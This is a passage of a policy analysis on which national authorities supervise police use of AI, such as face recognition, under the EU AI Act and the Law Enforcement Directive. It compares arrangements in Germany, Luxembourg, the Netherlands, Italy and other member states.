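Suppose a supervisor suspects that a force's face-matching software misidentifies women more often than men. The supervisor can demand the manufacturer's documentation and the data sets used to train and test the system, by remote access if necessary. It can ask for the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and audits have not settled the question.

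Access to the manufacturer's own test results adds to supervisors' powers under the LED, which cover the police and those who process data for them. Those powers would not normally extend to a company that only sold the software to the police. The test results should help supervisors who know too little about police technology.

Some forces develop their own software. Under Article 78, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, the technical documentation for that software stays on police premises. The supervisor must be able to see or copy it immediately on request, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it, so an authority without cleared staff could not use this power.

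If the system breaks the rules, the supervisor must require the company or the force to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The French authority has given ministries more than a year under the LED. If the company or force does nothing, the supervisor can prohibit or restrict the system in its own country. It must then tell the Commission and the other states, and if another state's authority objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. If the measure is justified, every state must also restrict the system, which no supervisor's order under the LED can require.

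The supervisor can even act against a system that meets all the requirements if it still endangers people's fundamental rights.

The AI Act gives complainants fewer rights than the LED does. Under the AI Act, anyone may complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. Complainants' rights under the LED include going to court if the supervisor does not update them on their complaint for three months.

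Most of these powers will matter little before December 2027, but the ban on live identification needs a supervisor now.

### What stays out of public view

Other public bodies that use high-risk AI must register it in a database that anyone can search. Police entries are closed to the public, and they leave out how the system works, what data it uses, and the impact assessment summaries that other public bodies must provide. A supervisor who reads a police entry learns which force uses which product, but has to ask the force or the manufacturer for the rest.

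Only the national supervisors mentioned in Article 74(8) may read the closed section. On the most natural reading, a data protection authority loses access if its government assigns supervision of police AI to another body. It would still inspect a police force's databases under the LED, but could not look up which AI systems the force had registered.

Confidentiality rules also limit what supervisors can tell each other. If the Belgian supervisor finds a fault in a product that Dutch police also use, it can warn the Dutch supervisor about the product but cannot share sensitive operational data about Belgian police work. If publishing what it learned in confidence would endanger public or national security, the Dutch supervisor must first consult the Belgian supervisor and the Belgian police.

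### Equality bodies and other rights authorities

Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, can obtain documents about a high-risk system if they need them for their work. If the documents do not show whether the system discriminates, for example, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve them closely.

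The Digital Omnibus changed how these bodies get the documents. Originally they could request the documents directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now they must ask that authority, which obtains the documents from the company or the police where necessary. These bodies keep any powers they already have under other laws.

EDRi and eight other organisations objected in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the detour would cause delay and weaken independent oversight, particularly of police and migration authorities. They conceded that the new text is better than it might have been because it protects existing powers. Ireland's human rights and equality commission (IHREC) had asked in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* for changes that would let such bodies obtain, understand and use the documents promptly.

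The requirement that rights authorities work through the market surveillance authority matters most where that authority is slow or does not yet exist. Where there is none, an equality body that suspects a predictive policing system of targeting Roma families would have nobody to send its request to. All 27 EU states have named their rights authorities, from one in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Belgium, Germany and Spain, but many have not named a market surveillance authority.

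### Designations so far

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, keeps the most detailed public list of national authorities. On 17 June 2026 it stood as follows:

| Status | States |
|---|---|
| Authorities designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Draft law, announcement or partial designation (12) | Czechia, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
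| No authority designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Germany has since passed its law, bringing the total to ten. The 18 states in the lower two rows all missed the August 2025 deadline at least in part. So did Italy, Slovenia and Finland, whose laws took effect between October 2025 and January 2026. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that has appointed no authority, as it did when states were late in passing their LED laws.

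Official information is less complete. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* named a contact point for only eight states, three of them provisional. In August *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. The institute, however, lists three Danish authorities under a 2025 law. Both could be right if that law covers only some of the Act's duties.

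None of these lists reliably shows who supervises police, because they usually name the main authority and a state may have a separate one for the police. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* examined the 14 national structures known a week before the deadline and found that several gave data protection authorities a role, mostly in market surveillance, while others left them out. The institute's list includes data protection authorities among the market surveillance authorities in Denmark and Malta, and in the draft laws of Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovakia.

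Some entries suggest problems. Hungary's market surveillance authority is its minister for enterprise development, and a member of the government cannot be free from government influence. If Hungary has no other supervisor for police AI, it breaches Article 74(8). The minister would then be responsible for checking the face searches that Hungarian police can now run for minor offences. Slovakia's draft divides some of the work between the data protection office and the justice ministry, which raises the same question about independence if the ministry's share includes the police.

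### Germany's chamber

The German government gave most AI supervision to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. It proposed that a special chamber inside the agency, instead of the data protection authorities, supervise the sensitive areas in Article 74(8).

The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the final law of 22 July, makes the agency's president and vice-presidents the chamber's three members. The chamber must act "completely independently" and may not seek or accept instructions. It uses the agency's staff and resources, and staff answer only to the chamber's members while they work for it. From 2027 it must report to the Bundestag by 31 March each year.

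The Bundesrat warned in its opinion of 27 March, published in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), that the planned chamber might not meet Articles 41 to 44 of the LED. It asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities, partly to avoid infringement proceedings. Under the final law, all three members of the chamber still come from the agency's leadership.

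The objection is serious. The clause on instructions repeats the LED almost word for word, but the LED also requires members with the right experience and an authority with its own staff. The chamber's members hold their seats because they run a network regulator, and their employees answer to the same three people whether they work for the chamber or the agency. The agency must also promote AI, for example through test environments for companies, so the same leaders must both promote AI and decide how strictly to treat the industry's products when police use them.

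The government can answer that Article 74(8) expressly allows another authority and that the ban on instructions is binding law. The legislature also wrote an open political veto into the same statute for federal tax offices' use of AI, where the agency needs the finance ministry's agreement before it enforces the Act. It gave no ministry that power over the chamber.

A less noticed clause bars the chamber from reviewing whether an order for a particular live search, or for a search of recordings under Article 26(10), met the Act's conditions. There is good reason not to have an authority second-guess a judge's order, but the clause also bars the chamber from reviewing how police then used the system in that case.

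Suppose a future federal law let the Federal Police use live recognition inside Frankfurt's main station, and officers kept searching after the judge's order had expired. The chamber could check the software but not that search. The federal data protection commissioner could examine the search but could not order the Federal Police to do anything, because Germany has never transposed the LED's corrective powers for that force. The person concerned could sue, but only if she found out about the search. The limits on the chamber and the commissioner have different origins, and removing either would solve most of the problem.

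Outside the station, the chamber has no role. State law determines who supervises AI that state bodies use, and the states run most of Germany's police. Up to 16 more authorities could therefore assess police AI, and four of them might examine very similar Palantir platforms. The Bundesrat asked for a clause letting states transfer this work to the Federal Network Agency by treaty, arguing that the states would otherwise compete for the same few experts. Under the final law, a centre at the agency only coordinates and advises. People can send complaints to a single office at the agency, which forwards each complaint and tells the complainant which authority is responsible.

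### Luxembourg and the Netherlands

Luxembourg's government proposed the opposite arrangement in a draft law of December 2024, which would make the National Commission for Data Protection the main market surveillance authority for AI and the national contact point. If parliament adopts it, inspectors examining a police database under the LED could check the AI that searches it during the same visit. They could also read the non-public part of the EU register.

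The same authority would also supervise companies' AI products, and complaints about them would take up time it could spend on police systems, as GDPR complaints already do. Luxembourg had chosen an authority before most other states, but the draft law was still before parliament in June 2026, eighteen months after the government introduced it, so no authority yet had the power to act.

The Dutch draft of April 2026 divides supervision among ten authorities that already supervise particular sectors. The data protection authority and the State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure, which had published joint recommendations on how to organise supervision, would coordinate them. This would combine legal and technical expertise, but it would also add to the work of a data protection authority that says it needs about twice its 2025 budget.

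### Italy's two candidates

Italy, the first member state to pass a national law implementing the AI Act, made the National Cybersecurity Agency its market surveillance authority. The agency has technical staff but works under the prime minister's direction, so it could hardly meet the LED's conditions for supervising police.

The institute's list shows no separate supervisor for the Italian police, and the government's explanatory report mentions notices only to the Garante. If the government regards the Garante as the police's market surveillance authority too, one notice is enough and the arrangement probably complies with Article 74(8). If the cybersecurity agency has that role, the police should be notifying it as well, and it is not independent. Italian police can already use live recognition, so the government should say publicly which authority has the role.

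### Data protection authority or technical regulator?

In 2024 the EDPB argued that data protection authorities should supervise police AI because they already have the required independence and experience with police data. In a later joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor on the Digital Omnibus, it again asked for a clear role for these authorities, according to a summary on Mondaq.

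German industry groups preferred the Federal Network Agency. *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), from the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband, welcomed the chamber as specialised, technically competent and likely to apply the rules uniformly, which gives companies legal certainty. *Stellungnahme KI VO* (Kilian, 2026), a statement to the Bundestag from a business perspective, also supported the agency, arguing that effective enforcement needs the same level of supervision throughout the country.

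The argument that data protection authorities lack the expertise to supervise police AI has some force, since most of them lack IT resources. But a telecoms regulator would start with little knowledge of criminal procedure or detective work. It is probably easier to hire engineers than to make a regulator independent, because independence depends on who appoints its members and who can dismiss them.

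Supporters of a single AI regulator also say that it avoids conflicting orders. This is true for a company that sells the same face-matching software to airports and police, because one authority would assess it for both. But a single AI regulator can create conflicts for the police, because the LED and GDPR leave the data protection authority its powers whichever body enforces the AI Act. The regulator could accept a system and the data protection authority could then ban the processing. The data protection authority is therefore the only body that can enforce both the AI Act and data protection law for the police.

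Data protection authorities' independence gives more reason for confidence than their record does. Outside Belgium, whose supervisor deals only with police, they have rarely ordered police to limit or stop processing data. By June 2026 Belgium had not appointed any authority under the AI Act, though its telecoms regulator was likely to be the main one. Belgium could satisfy Article 74(8) without creating a new body by having its existing police supervisor oversee police AI.

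### New duties without new money

In January 2026 the EDPB warned that data protection authorities lack resources for police supervision. It stressed that inspectors need to understand the law, the technology and police operations, a combination that is expensive to recruit. It added in its press release that authorities need more staff for new tasks under recent EU laws. Its examples were EU databases such as the Entry/Exit System, not the AI Act, but in many states the same small teams would handle both.

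The AI Act requires member states to give market surveillance authorities adequate staff, money and technical equipment. The LED contains a similar duty, but most supervisors still consider themselves short of resources. If a government makes its data protection authority responsible for supervising police AI without adding posts, the authority will probably carry out fewer inspections of police databases.

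Another body would also have to pay for staff who know both software and policing. Section 4 of the German law does not set the number of posts in the chamber. The chamber's first activity report, due by 31 March 2027, could show how many people are doing the work.
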